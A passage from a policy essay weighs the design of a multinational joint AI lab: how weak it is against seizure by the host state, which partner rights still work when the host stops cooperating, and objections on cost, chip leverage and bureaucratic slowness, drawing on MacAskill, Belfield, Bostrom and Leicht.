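The design is weakest against a seizure by the host. Daily permission needs hardware that nobody sells yet, and the observers would be outnumbered at a site where the American contractor knows every machine. The host could also secretly copy a model during training. The partners would still hold half the chips afterwards, and six of them could decrypt the last finished model and carry on as a lab of eight. But they would have lost the contractor, and an American ban on chip sales would leave them further behind every month.

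### Objections to the whole idea

In his note for Forethought, MacAskill lists benefits that could give the leading state a reason to sign such an agreement: shared costs, foreign researchers who might otherwise refuse to help one country dominate, American recruits more willing to accept heavy security, and guaranteed priority access to chips. Belfield adds that a joint project would frighten rivals less, because a leader could hardly persuade several allies in secret to join a surprise attack.

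The cost argument is weak. The eight partners would pay 15% of a $1 trillion project, or $150 billion, and American companies have found plenty of money without them. The chip argument is better, because the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea could refuse to supply a project that excludes them. MacAskill also lists harsher threats, up to strikes on data centres, which he thinks governments might consider if they expected superintelligence soon. He argues that these threats may not need to be very credible, since his plan leaves the United States in control of nearly everything.

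That argument does not carry over to the mixed design, which asks Washington to accept that training on its own soil would need daily permission. The United States has less reason to grant rights the more they protect partners. That objection seems right for now. MacAskill's note is meant for a sudden change in political mood. He thinks a joint project is more likely if American leaders come to expect AI that rapidly improves itself, though he considers it less likely that they will. Washington would give up little by granting the smaller rights, such as the vote on releasing weights, and they might be available sooner.

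A second objection is that treaty rights fail when power shifts. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* gives partners a further reason to worry about this. If one government built AGI alone, the others could still threaten war or withhold parts of the chip supply chain until they got access to the weights. A consortium would weaken that outside check because it would be stronger than a single government, could contain the whole supply chain and would face fewer adversaries.

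It is better to rank rights by whether they still work when the host stops cooperating than to rely on property law, Bostrom's answer, which did not help Anthropic's customers in June. A sealed machine in Tokyo, chips in Canada and a supply promise that lapses would all still work, at least for a while, but a board seat would not. Even the rights that still work only give countries more time, and they might give very little against a host whose AI had given it overwhelming military superiority.

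The most common complaint is that a lab run by committee would fall behind. MacAskill concedes that bureaucracy could let competitors overtake the project, and that incompetence could lead to disaster. Bostrom finds it unclear whether a joint lab modelled on CERN could match the speed of a company, and doubts that any version feasible today would be big enough to lead decisively. He also points out that a joint body can still have rivals. The Soviet Union responded to Intelsat by founding Intersputnik, and several countries launched their own satellites.

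Some of the slowness comes from security rather than committees. Belfield describes secure government workplaces as cramped, windowless rooms where staff may not bring their phones or use ordinary office software, and he expects such rules to hurt recruitment and slow research. A purely American project would have the same problem if it took theft seriously. Companies also pause training. OpenAI's pause in the summer of 2026 lasted two weeks, nearly five times as long as a 72-hour halt. A short list of reserved matters would probably delay the lab less than its own security would.

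A lab without the United States would start behind, which makes the complaint much harder to answer. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* replies that even a lab that missed the frontier would be partly worth the investment, because it would bring researchers home and leave useful data and infrastructure. Leicht, who rejects any cheaper version, expects the European Commission in particular to water the plan down, as he says it did with the gigafactories. The *Blueprint* concedes that only frontier-level models would reduce member countries' dependence. A government that had forgone its own programme for a lab that fell six months behind would probably end up buying American models as well.
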